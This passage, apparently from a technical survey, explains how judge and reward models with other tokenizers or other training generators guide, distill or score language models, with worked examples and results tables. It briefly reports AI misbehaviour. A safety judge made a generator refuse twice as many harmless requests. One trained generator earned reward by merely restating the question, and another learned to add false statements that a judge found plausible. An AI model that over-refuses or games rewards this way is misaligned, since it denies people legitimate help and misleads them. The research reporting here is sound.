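The third algorithm, token-level intersection, sets the draft model's probability to zero for every token missing from the target's vocabulary and rescales the rest to add up to 1, without ever converting the drafted tokens into text. Suppose the draft model gives "a", "b" and "c" a probability of one-third each, while the target has only "a" and "b", with one-half each. Without rescaling, the usual rule would reject every "c" and accept two-thirds of the drafted tokens. After rescaling, the draft model also gives "a" and "b" one-half each, so the rule accepts every token. The output still follows the target's distribution because the rule works for any draft distribution.

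The method can't use a draft token that the target's tokenizer would split into several tokens. For example, if the draft model's vocabulary contains "aa" and the target's contains only "a", the method excludes "aa" even though both models could generate the same text.

Timor and colleagues timed this algorithm on several pairs of models, using 30 prompts per pair. The table shows the speedup in time per token over the target alone, so 2.0 means twice as fast. The last column shows ordinary speculative decoding with a draft model that shares the target's vocabulary.

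| Target and task | Draft with a different vocabulary | Draft with the same vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long documents | 2.0 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 3.4 (Llama-3.2-1B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news summaries | 0.7 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 1.2 (Llama-3.2-1B) |
| Gemma-2-9B, news summaries | 1.3 (Vicuna-68M) | 1.1 (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, long documents | 0.9 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 1.0 (Llama-3.2-1B) |

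A draft with the target's own vocabulary was usually the better choice. The exception was Gemma, where the Vicuna draft has only 68 million parameters and runs quickly. The new algorithms are most useful when no small model shares the target's vocabulary, as with Microsoft's Phi-4, whose vocabulary differs even from that of the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the draft, Phi-4 generated text 1.5 times as fast on long documents, while Phi-3.5-mini as the draft gave almost no gain. Exact matching produced the largest speedup between different vocabularies. With a small StarCoder model as its draft, CodeLlama-13B dropped from 132 to 46 milliseconds per token on a set of source code.

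The overlap between two vocabularies is a poor guide to how well they work together. Vicuna's vocabulary contains only 12% of the tokens in Gemma's, but Timor and colleagues found that it contains 99% of those that appeared in 50 summarization prompts. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. In *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding*, Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) counted tokens in a large text sample and found that 12.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary made up 95% of the text. Overlap can also be lower among the tokens that appear in prompts. Qwen2-0.5B's vocabulary contains 32% of the tokens in Mixtral-8x22B's, but only 24% of those that appeared in prompts with long documents.

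When the draft and target share few of the tokens they actually use, the draft can't propose most of what the target would write. The same paper suggests moving some of the draft's probability to the missing tokens, using a table of which tokens tend to occur together. In a simulation where the draft had only 500 of 200,000 tokens, this kept the acceptance rate at 26.7%. However, the simulation used artificial target distributions, so the method still needs to be tested on real pairs of models. The formula for the fast version also contains the target's own probabilities, which in practice aren't available until the target has run.

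### Steering a model that has another vocabulary

In speculative decoding, a bad translation between vocabularies costs only time. In guided decoding, it changes the text.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed ALIGNBEAM for models that answer harmful requests too readily, including some fine-tuned on medicine or finance. The judge is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model with safety training, and it steers only the beginning of the answer. At each step, the program takes the judge's 50 most probable tokens, converts each to text and splits that text into tokens with the generator's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, its new score is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. For example, if the judge gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and the generator gives it 0.1, equal weights produce a score of 0.4. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

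Some of the judge's tokens don't translate into a single generator token. For example, the generator's tokenizer splits the judge's token "unh" into "un" and "h". The default version of ALIGNBEAM drops such tokens, and another version credits the first piece, "un". About 12% of the judge's tokens needed one of these rules when the two models came from different families. The generator also can't choose any token that isn't among the translated ones at that step, however probable it was.

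In most tests, the program mixed the two models for only the first six tokens. It prepared three openings this way, let the generator finish each one alone, and had a second copy of the judge pick the safest answer. Refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on average across five generators, four of which had a different vocabulary from the judge. Most of the improvement came from the first few tokens. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, mixing just three raised refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%.

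The judge's safety training explains only part of this gain. When Chawla and colleagues used a version of the judge without safety training, the procedure still produced about half of it. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests more elaborately, refusals rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar translation to guide models that describe images. The method multiplies the generator's probability for each token by the judge's probability raised to a chosen power. This applies the standard compromise formula one token at a time, with the logarithm of the judge's probability as the score. Guidance from a judge of about 1.5 billion parameters reduced the false statements that several larger models made about images.

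### Matching spans of characters

Dropping a token discards part of what the judge has computed. Matching characters instead keeps all of it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) does this in a training method whose reward is the log-probability that a model from another family gives to the generator's answer. The method needs no reference answers or human preferences.

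The simplest version splits the whole answer into tokens with the judge's tokenizer and averages the judge's log-probabilities for those tokens. This doesn't require aligning the two models' tokens, but it gives only one score per answer. To reward individual tokens, Gorbett and Shirazi divide each judge token's log-probability among the generator tokens it overlaps, in proportion to the number of characters they share.

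In the "unhappy" example, the natural logarithms of the judge's two probabilities, 0.16 and 0.75, are −1.83 and −0.29. The generator's token "un" covers two of the three letters in "unh", so it receives two-thirds of −1.83, or −1.22. The token "happy" receives the remaining −0.61 and all of the −0.29, for a total of −0.90. The two rewards add up to −2.12, the logarithm of 0.12, which is the judge's probability for the whole word.

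The total is exact, but the division is a convention. The judge computed one probability for "unh", which is no evidence that two-thirds of the improbability came from "un". Gorbett and Shirazi themselves call the token-level reward a heuristic.

The generators had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges were mostly Google's Gemma models. For each prompt, the generator wrote eight answers, and training favoured tokens with higher rewards than the tokens at the same position in the other answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each generator's answers from before and after training. With a tie counted as half a win, the trained versions won 52.5% to 71.4% of the comparisons.

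When Qwen2.5-0.5B was the generator, the trained model won 63.0% of comparisons against the original with a copy of the generator as judge, and 70.0% with a much larger Gemma judge. The Gemma judge differs in both size and family, although a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the smaller Qwen judge. A judge with random weights still gave 55.8%, so part of the gain doesn't come from anything the judge has learned.

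### When a teacher scores every token

On-policy distillation requires closer token alignment because the judge has to supply a whole probability distribution for every token. The student model generates an answer, and the teacher model judges it by computing its own next-token probabilities at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three student-teacher pairs with different tokenizers. They found the positions where one student token and one teacher token covered exactly the same characters. At those positions, they kept only the tokens found in both vocabularies, rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1, and trained the student to reduce the KL divergence between the two distributions.

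In the table, vocabulary overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either vocabulary. Accuracy is an average over mathematics and programming tests.

| Teacher and student | Vocabulary overlap | Student tokens aligned one to one | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 94% | 27.0 | 32.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B and Phi-4-mini | 39% | 97% | 36.6 | 42.5 |
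| Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 65% | 86% | 29.6 | 47.4 |

The pair with the least overlap had the best alignment, again because overlap counts rare tokens as heavily as common ones. At the aligned positions, the shared tokens also held about 99% or more of each model's probability on average. Hou and colleagues kept at least 96% of the improvement even when training compared the models on only the student's 16 most probable shared tokens.

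Hou and colleagues also tried to use the remaining 3% to 14% of student tokens, which fall in spans like "unhappy". For each span, they multiplied the token probabilities within each model, as with the 0.10 and 0.12 above, and added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the logarithms of the two products. They tried six weights for this penalty on each of the three pairs. In all 18 settings, average accuracy was lower with the penalty than without it, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points. These aren't 18 independent tests, because they share only three baselines, but accuracy also tended to fall further as the weight increased.

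Hou and colleagues suggest that the added penalty pulled the student's weights in an unhelpful direction. A gradient gives the direction and size of the weight change that a training objective produces. They compared the gradient from the aligned positions with the gradient from the unaligned spans, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The cosine stayed between −0.02 and 0.07 for the first two pairs. For Granite and Qwen, it rose from −0.36 to about zero. The gradient from the spans also grew relative to the other one in all three pairs. With Qwen and Llama, it grew from 0.29 to 1.94 times the size of the other.

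This does not establish the cause. Only the Granite and Qwen pair showed clear opposition, and only early in training. In the other pairs, the spans mostly pushed the student in an unrelated direction. By the end of training, even the gradients from two random halves of the aligned positions agreed only weakly, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.25. Hou and colleagues also measured these gradients in students trained without the penalty, not in the ones that had lost accuracy. They write only that the gradients "may help explain" the drop in accuracy.

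The result doesn't show that unaligned spans are useless, either, because the penalty compares only one probability per span, which is much less information than a whole distribution. Another method, SimCT, treats short groups of tokens as extra units for comparison, and its developers reported that this helped. In Hou and colleagues' tests, however, SimCT scored 0.8 to 1.3 points below training on the aligned positions alone.

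### Working in bytes

Another option is to have both models work in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each letter in plain English is one byte, so "unhappy" is the same seven bytes whichever tokenizer a model uses. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) both derive next-byte probabilities from existing token-based models.

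The calculation has to consider every way of splitting the text so far into tokens. Suppose the text begins with "un" and the judge has three tokens that fit: "unh" with probability 0.16, "und" with 0.10 and "un" with 0.04. After the token "un", the judge gives only a 5% chance to tokens that start with "h", because its training text nearly always had "unh" as one token. The probability that the text begins with "unh" is 0.16 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.162, and the probability that it begins with "un" is 0.30. The chance that the next letter is "h" is therefore 0.162 / 0.30, or 54%.

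A program that gave the judge the token "un" and read its next prediction would find 5%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* calls this the prompt boundary problem, which affects any method that stops the generator in the middle of one of the judge's tokens.

Once both models' probabilities refer to bytes, a program can average or multiply them byte by byte. The paper used this to combine three models and to transfer the effects of post-training to a model with a different tokenizer. The method needs next-token probabilities from both models, so it doesn't work with a reward model that returns a single number or a commercial model that returns only text. The program also has to choose each byte separately, while ordinary decoding might need only one or two choices for a whole word.

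### When the judge has to read unfinished choices

In all these cases, the judge reads text whose words are already chosen. Diffusion language models, however, start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at a time, in any order, so the judge may have to score an answer in which many words are still undecided.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) guides diffusion language models with the gradient of a reward model, which shows how changes to the generator's probabilities would affect the score. A reward model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. For a blank, the program can supply an average of these vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities, so that the gradient covers every candidate token at once. But the reward model was trained only on real tokens, and its scores become unreliable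 when the average is far from any real token's vector. The method therefore uses mostly the average where the generator is confident, and mostly the vector of one sampled token where it isn't.

To form this average, the judge needs a vector for every token in the generator's vocabulary. When the generator was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 45% of its tokens had no match in the vocabulary of a judge built on Llama, and 55% had no match in that of a judge built on Qwen. Tejaswi and colleagues gave the unmatched tokens a vector of zeros, which leaves them without a gradient.

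Guidance still beat best-of-N. These are the scores of the best of four answers on three sets of prompts:

| Judge and method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based judge, best-of-N | 5.34 | 5.92 | 9.05 |
| Llama-based judge, gradient guidance | 6.40 | 6.51 | 9.74 |
| Qwen-based judge, best-of-N | 1.77 | 2.29 | 3.90 |
| Qwen-based judge, gradient guidance | 2.80 | 3.19 | 4.85 |

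A likely reason is that the unmatched half of the vocabulary contains mostly rare tokens, as in the distillation study. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the guided answers took more computation and were scored by the same judge that guided them. In tests with another generator whose tokenizer matched the judge's, an outside judge also scored the guided answers higher, but only slightly. On RewardBench 2 prompts, for example, they averaged 4.25, against 4.15 for best-of-N.

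Tejaswi and colleagues also trained generators on their own guided answers. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning method, this raised the average reward by up to 0.90 for the generator with the matching tokenizer and by up to 0.52 for LLaDA. The two generators differ in other ways too, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole gap.

### Aligned text and wrong judgments

These repairs connect the judge's scores to the text the generator wrote, but they don't make the scores right. In Cross-Model Entropy, the judge can compute the probability of every word correctly and still reward a false statement that sounds plausible. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered only "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. After training, it added, falsely, that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than three million people.

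The formula for the reward shows why this can happen. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer, then

average reward = −(entropy of the generator) − (KL divergence from the judge)

Entropy measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over different answers. The average reward therefore rises as the generator becomes more like the judge and as its answers vary less. The reward would be highest if the generator always wrote the answer to which the judge assigns the highest probability, whether or not that answer is true. A penalty for drifting from the original generator could limit this collapse onto one answer, but Gorbett and Shirazi set the penalty's weight to zero in their experiments. They saw no such collapse, though they tested only short training runs.

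ALIGNBEAM passes on its judge's faults in the same way. The judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, sometimes refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Under its guidance, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on such requests rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. Chawla and colleagues tried giving the judge more or less weight, but the rate stayed near 20%, and they attribute this to the judge's tendency to refuse. They suggest that a better-calibrated judge, or a weight adjusted to each prompt, could help.

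## Scoring unfinished text that another model will finish

Even a judge that interprets the generator's text correctly and has the relevant subject knowledge can steer the generator badly if the text is unfinished. The value of an unfinished solution is the chance that it will end well, which depends on the model that writes the rest.

Developers often train process reward models without human labels. They take a partial solution, have a language model finish it many times, and use the share of correct endings as the score. Suppose a problem allows two openings. Opening A leads to a short algebraic argument, and opening B leads to a slow check of cases. The model that supplied the training labels is good at algebra, but the generator isn't:

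| Opening | Labelling model finishes correctly | Generator finishes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 60% |

A judge that has perfectly learned the labelling model's success rates scores opening A at 0.9 and opening B at 0.7. A search that keeps the higher-scoring opening picks A, which gives the generator a 20% chance of success. Choosing B would give it a 60% chance, and choosing between the two at random would give it 40%.

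*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits a judge's error into two parts that match this example:

score − generator's rate = (score − labelling model's rate) + (labelling model's rate − generator's rate)

The first part is 0 for both openings, and the second is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. More training on the same kind of labels can shrink only the first part. The second part does harm here because it differs between the openings. If the labelling model were 30 points better than the generator from both openings, the judge would overrate both but still choose B.

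### The ideal rule for the next token

The same dependence follows from the standard target for guidance, p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / b). That formula concerns complete outputs, but a program has to choose one token at a time. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and t a possible next token. To find the target's probability for t, we add up the target probabilities of all complete outputs that begin with s and t, then divide by the total for all outputs that begin with s. The generator's probability for each output is a product over its tokens, so the tokens already written cancel. This leaves

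p*(t|s) = p(t|s) · M(s, t) / M(s)

Here M(s) is the average of exp(r/b) over the generator's own completions of s, and M(s, t) is the same average after adding t. If we define the value of a text as V(s) = b · ln M(s), the rule becomes

p*(t|s) = p(t|s) · exp((V(s, t) − V(s)) / b)

The ideal judge for token-level guidance therefore scores a text by how the generator would finish it. This value equals the plain score r only when the text is complete, and r does not depend on who wrote the text.

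Suppose that in the example a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, b is 0.5, and the generator is equally likely to write either opening. The average M is then 2.28 for A and 4.83 for B, so the ideal rule chooses B 68% of the time. If M is calculated from the labelling model's success rates instead, it is 6.75 for A and 5.47 for B, and the rule chooses A 55% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained judges to predict this value instead of the plain success rate. With b = 0.5, a partial solution that the generator finishes correctly 20% of the time has a value of 0.41. The value is higher than the success rate because guidance will favour the good endings. It falls towards the success rate as b grows and, for any text with some chance of success, approaches 1 as b shrinks towards zero.

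The formula applies only to completions from the original generator. A generator that already follows the target would finish the same text correctly 65% of the time, and the formula would then give 0.82, twice the correct value. For completions from such a generator, Zhang and colleagues derive a pessimistic average, −b · ln E[exp(−r/b)], where E is the average over its completions, which again gives 0.41. So even when the right model supplies the completions, the correct calculation changes as guidance or training changes that model.

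### Token-level guidance in practice

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) steers a generator with a small reward model. At each position, the program takes the generator's most probable tokens, appends each to the text so far, and has the reward model score the extended text from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the guidance, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 0.2 and 0.9, setting β = 2 changes their probabilities to 0.27 and 0.73.

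The judge for toxic language was GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on two million comments that people had rated. Although it was not trained on text from the models it guided, it made GPT-2 Large and Meta's LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, less toxic. It added only about 3% to the computation for the largest model.

This is partly because the judge was trained to predict a comment's final rating from every opening of that comment, with longer openings counting for more. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, show that the best prediction for an opening is a weighted average of the ratings of all training texts that begin with it. The score therefore depends on how people in the training data continued the opening, not on how the generator would. This probably matters little for toxicity, because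 a comment that opens with an insult is toxic whoever finishes it, but the opening of a mathematical solution determines much less about the finished text.

A judge trained only on complete texts may give unfinished ones meaningless scores. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual training on pairs of complete answers does not constrain the scores of partial ones. A judge could fit its training data perfectly by scoring complete texts correctly and every unfinished text 0, but it would then provide no guidance until the final token.

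Rashid and colleagues instead trained the judge on pairs of openings, treating the opening of the preferred answer as the better one. The difference between two openings' scores then reflects how likely the first is to belong to the preferred answer. This makes the scores meaningful but doesn't produce the ideal rule. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different target distributions, one for texts of the current length and one for texts one token shorter.

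To see why these targets conflict, suppose an opening has two possible next tokens, and the judge's scores multiply their probabilities by 1 and 3. A generator that picks each token half the time gives an average multiplier of 2, while one that picks the first token 90% of the time gives 1.2. The targets for the two lengths agree only if each opening's multiplier equals the average over its next tokens, times a constant shared by all openings. The same judge can therefore be consistent for one generator and inconsistent for another. Calculating the exact rule would require summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

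Rashid and colleagues compared several methods by the average score that a separate use of a full-text reward model gave to 100 outputs:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Judge trained on complete texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Judge trained on the generator's completions | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Judge trained on pairs of openings | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
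| Best of 10 complete outputs | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The judge trained on the generator's own completions is closest in principle to the ideal rule, but it came last among the guided methods. Training a judge to predict the right quantity doesn't help much if its predictions are inaccurate. This kind of judge also needs retraining for each new generator. In dialogue, the differences between the three guided methods are smaller than the sampling error.

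Best-of-10 did far better than any of them on dialogue and general instructions, but Rashid and colleagues estimate that it adds nine times the generator's computation. Guiding Llama-2-7B with their small judge added about half the generator's computation.

### Guidance from a tuned model and its untuned version

A pair of language models can replace a reward model. Suppose developers have tuned a small model to write better answers and kept the untuned version. At each position, a program can divide the tuned model's probability for a token by the untuned model's, then multiply a larger generator's probability for that token by the result. If tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, the program doubles it in the large one and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Troshin and colleagues describe a related method, DExperts, which uses one model trained on text with the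 desired quality and another trained on text without it.

The ideal rule shows what this ratio measures. If tuning brought the small model exactly to its target, then

b · ln(tuned(t|s) / untuned(t|s)) = V(s, t) − V(s)

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a general version of this relation that also allows each token to earn its own reward. The logarithm of the ratio is the change in value that the token brings. But V here is an average over the small untuned model's completions, and the large generator may finish the text differently.

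This problem disappears over a whole answer. When we add up the changes in value from the first token to the last, the intermediate values cancel, leaving r(x, y) − V(x). V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so in theory the pair can rank complete answers correctly for any generator, even if its scores for single tokens are right only for the small model.

The two openings illustrate how much accuracy is lost. Suppose the small pair comes from a mathematics model that, before tuning, chose A and B equally often and finished them correctly 90% and 70% of the time, respectively. Suppose also that each opening leaves only one choice, between a right and a wrong ending. With b = 0.5, the ratio leads the generator to choose A 55% of the time, compared with an ideal of 32%. The pair also steers the ending, raising the generator's success rate from 20% to 65% after A and from 60% to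 92% after B. Overall accuracy is 77%, compared with 40% without guidance and 83% under the ideal rule. Guidance keeps most of its benefit because the ratio is reliable at the last choice, after which the generator has nothing left to write.

In practice, tuning reaches its target only approximately, so the ratio also contains training errors. The method needs next-token probabilities from all three models. If their vocabularies differ, it also needs one of the repairs for different tokenizers.

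### Search with a judge trained on another model's solutions

Step-by-step search on mathematics problems is a harder test of these ideas, because the first steps of a solution determine so little about the outcome. Liu and colleagues used seven process reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to guide Llama and Qwen generators. As described earlier, some of these judges made search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse than a majority vote. Similarly, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search improved steadily only when guided by Skywork-PRM-7B or the Qwen2.5-Math judges.

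Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to judges scoring unfamiliar solutions. However, none of the seven judges had been trained on solutions from the generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their training data came from Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama 2 and Qwen models. Unfamiliarity therefore can't by itself explain why only some judges failed. One likely reason is that some judges are better than others at spotting faulty steps.

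How developers clean their labels may also matter. A label based on completions can mark a wrong step as good because the labelling model often recovers from it. For the Qwen2.5-Math judges, the developers used a language model to find and remove such labels. The score then depends less on whether the labelling model can finish the solution and more on whether the step is correct, which doesn't depend on which model continues. That could be one reason these judges work with other generators, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately.

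Some of the judges' errors were unrelated to which model would finish the text. Liu and colleagues found such errors even on the kind of problem the judges had trained on. In one example, a correct simplification of √242 to 11√2 ended with a score of only 0.46. In another, a solution confused one side of a right triangle with its hypotenuse and still received 0.99.

The judge that led the search to the wrong answer, 660, had a different fault, which was that it gave high scores to short solutions. The solutions in its training data averaged 237 tokens, compared with 333 for the related judge that led to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges learned to favour the lengths they had seen. If so, a judge can learn the labelling model's style as well as its success rates.

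### Why choosing every step makes the error worse

With the weaker judges, Liu and colleagues usually got better results from best-of-N than from search. The two openings show why. If the generator writes four complete solutions without guidance, there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct. That chance falls to 59% if a search commits to opening A first and rises to 97% if it commits to B.

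The longer a solution is, the more chances a search has to commit to a wrong step. If the judge makes ten choices and gets each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. Keeping several partial solutions at each step makes a single error less likely to ruin the search. Best-of-N avoids these choices because it scores only finished solutions.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, measured the difference on questions about images. They trained one judge on final answers only and another on partial answers as well. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks:

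| How the judge guides Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained on final answers | Trained on partial answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete answers | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Best of 8 at every step | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| Search that narrows as it goes | 58.1 | 62.4 |

The judge trained on final answers lost 4.7 points when it had to choose every step, while the other judge lost 0.3. The narrowing search starts with 12 partial answers and keeps one fewer at each step until two remain. Hu and colleagues designed it this way because their judge made its largest errors when most of the answer was still unwritten.

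Best-of-N reduces the dependence on which model continues the text, but doesn't always remove it. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on labels from a Mistral model and ranked complete solutions by their lowest step score, so one low score could cause a solution to be rejected. When they used the judge on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, accuracy rose more slowly with N than it did for the Mistral model's own solutions. They suggest that the judge gave low scores to steps from which the Mistral model would have failed but the stronger model could succeed.

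A judge trained on a weaker model's solutions can still help a stronger model. In another of their tests, a judge trained on DeepSeek solutions raised OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.2% to 70.4% with eight samples. Accuracy was the same with 64 samples.

Step-by-step selection can be worth its risks when the generator is weak. Liu and colleagues found that search beat best-of-N for the smaller Qwen2.5 generators but did worse than best-of-N for the larger ones. A weak generator may rarely finish a correct solution, so best-of-N often has no correct solution to choose.

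### How much a matched judge gains

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of training data. They trained two judges from the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on solutions from different generators, then used each judge to guide Qwen2-VL-7B. The judge trained on Qwen2-VL-7B's own solutions led to an average score of 62.3, and the one trained on solutions from its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, led to 61.1. Combining both sets of data gave 62.4.

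The generator averaged about 53.8 without guidance, so the mismatched judge still provided most of the benefit. The matched judge did better on three of the four benchmarks and slightly worse on the other. This comparison is weak evidence about unrelated models, because the two generators belong to the same series and may finish solutions in similar ways.

Hu and colleagues also used their judge, trained on solutions by both 7B Qwen models, to guide four generators that had supplied no training data. The table pairs generators with nearly equal starting accuracy:

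| Generator | Alone | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-2B | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |

In both pairs, the Qwen generator gained nearly four points more than the InternVL one. Because the starting accuracies match, the gap is unlikely to come from one model having more room to improve. Hu and colleagues attribute it to InternVL's different writing style, which the judge wasn't trained on. They didn't train a judge on InternVL's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gap one would close.

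Changing the subject can affect a judge less than changing the generator. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-based judges choose among eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the generator scored 14.2 alone, 18.7 with a judge trained on code and 22.6 with a judge trained on mathematics. The mathematics judge also did better on two of the other three benchmarks. They found that the judges tended to choose solutions with similar underlying patterns, which fits the weaker transfer to InternVL. But the judges and generators in these programming tests all came from Qwen2.5, so the results don't cover a change of both subject and model family.

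### The case for a deliberately different model

So far, it seems that a judge should predict how the generator itself will finish. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that part of the score should come from a different model, which they call the prover. They measure a step's progress as the change in the prover's chance of success when the generator adds that step.

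Progress is how much a step changes the chance of success. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%, while another has a 25% chance and its next step raises this to 45%. A search that ranks partial solutions only by their chance of success keeps the first and may discard the second, even though the second solution's latest step was the useful one. Rewarding progress makes the search explore more.

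If the generator is weak, its own progress is a poor guide to which steps are good, because its chance of success stays near zero whatever it writes. In reinforcement learning, adding the generator's own progress to the usual reward for correct answers changes nothing, because the standard method already accounts for it. An extremely strong prover is also a poor guide. It can succeed from almost any starting point, so a useless step doesn't lower its chance of success.

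Setlur and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The prover's chance of success must vary enough between the steps the generator might take, and the prover must not disagree too strongly with the generator about which steps help. They prove a lower bound on the generator's improvement. The bound rises with the variation and falls with the disagreement. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both models' chances of success.

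One way to make a prover is to give the generator several attempts and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the generator's chance of success is p, the chance with K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose two possible steps leave the generator with a 5% and a 15% chance:

| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
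| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The difference between the steps is clearer when the prover, the model that finishes the text, gets four attempts, and it nearly disappears when the prover gets 64. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma generator, Setlur and colleagues found that a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. Search using four-attempt provers was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with a judge that scores complete answers.

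This kind of prover differs from the generator only in a limited sense, because its chance of success always rises with the generator's, so it never ranks two next steps in the opposite order. The labelling model in the earlier example ranks the two openings in the opposite order from the generator, which makes it a bad prover for this generator. If the labelling model is equally likely to choose either opening, its chance of success starts at 80%, so A counts as progress of +0.1 and B as −0.1. For the generator, A counts as −0.2 and B as +0.2.

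Setlur and colleagues also keep the generator's own chance of success in the score:

score of a step = generator's chance of success + α × prover's progress

The number α sets the prover's weight. With the labelling model as prover, opening A scores 0.2 + 0.1α and B scores 0.6 − 0.1α, so the search still chooses B unless α is greater than 2. The final choice among complete solutions uses only the generator's part of the score. The method therefore treats the value of unfinished text as dependent on which model finishes it, and adds the prover's score to make useful steps easier to identify. An ordinary process reward model trained on another generator's solutions lacks the current generator's part of the score, so nothing corrects it when the two generators differ.

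Setlur and colleagues also used separate models as provers. For search, the best prover for the 2B Gemma generator was the 9B model, and the best for the 9B generator was the 27B model. But for the 27B generator, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model. In reinforcement learning, the 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and 9B generators. Models trained this way were more than 7% more accurate than models trained on final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

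A weaker model can thus provide useful guidance if it continues some of the generator's steps more successfully than others. But all three models were Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same mathematics problems, so the experiments are better evidence for using a prover of different strength than for using one from another model family.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance. The generator learned to do little except restate the question. A strong prover could still solve the problem after each restatement, so each one earned a high reward.

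### Recent tests and the cost of a new judge

*HumblePRM* (2026) shows that step-level judges can work in training when the generator comes from a different model family. It trains models that read images to hold back when a situation is ambiguous. It used reward models built on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to train first a Qwen generator and then, without changing the reward models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The two generators differ in pretraining data, tokenizer and the component that reads images.

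With step-level rewards, Gemma's score rose from 60.08% to 63.17% on clear images and from 58.97% to 63.59% on ambiguous ones. With a judge that scored only complete answers, it rose to 62.58% on clear images but fell to 55.42% on ambiguous ones. The step-level judge therefore also worked with the new model family, which is evidence against the claim that a process reward model works only with the generator it was built for. The choice of model that continues the text may also matter less for recognising caution in a written step than for predicting the outcome of a proof.

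*rePIRL* (2026) tests the matched case. It used a fixed process reward model built from Qwen3-4B-Base to train a fresh copy of the same model on mathematics, with no reward for correct final answers. The trained model performed comparably to one trained on checked final answers. Neither experiment trains the same generator with both a matched and a mismatched judge, so neither measures how much a mismatch hurts performance.

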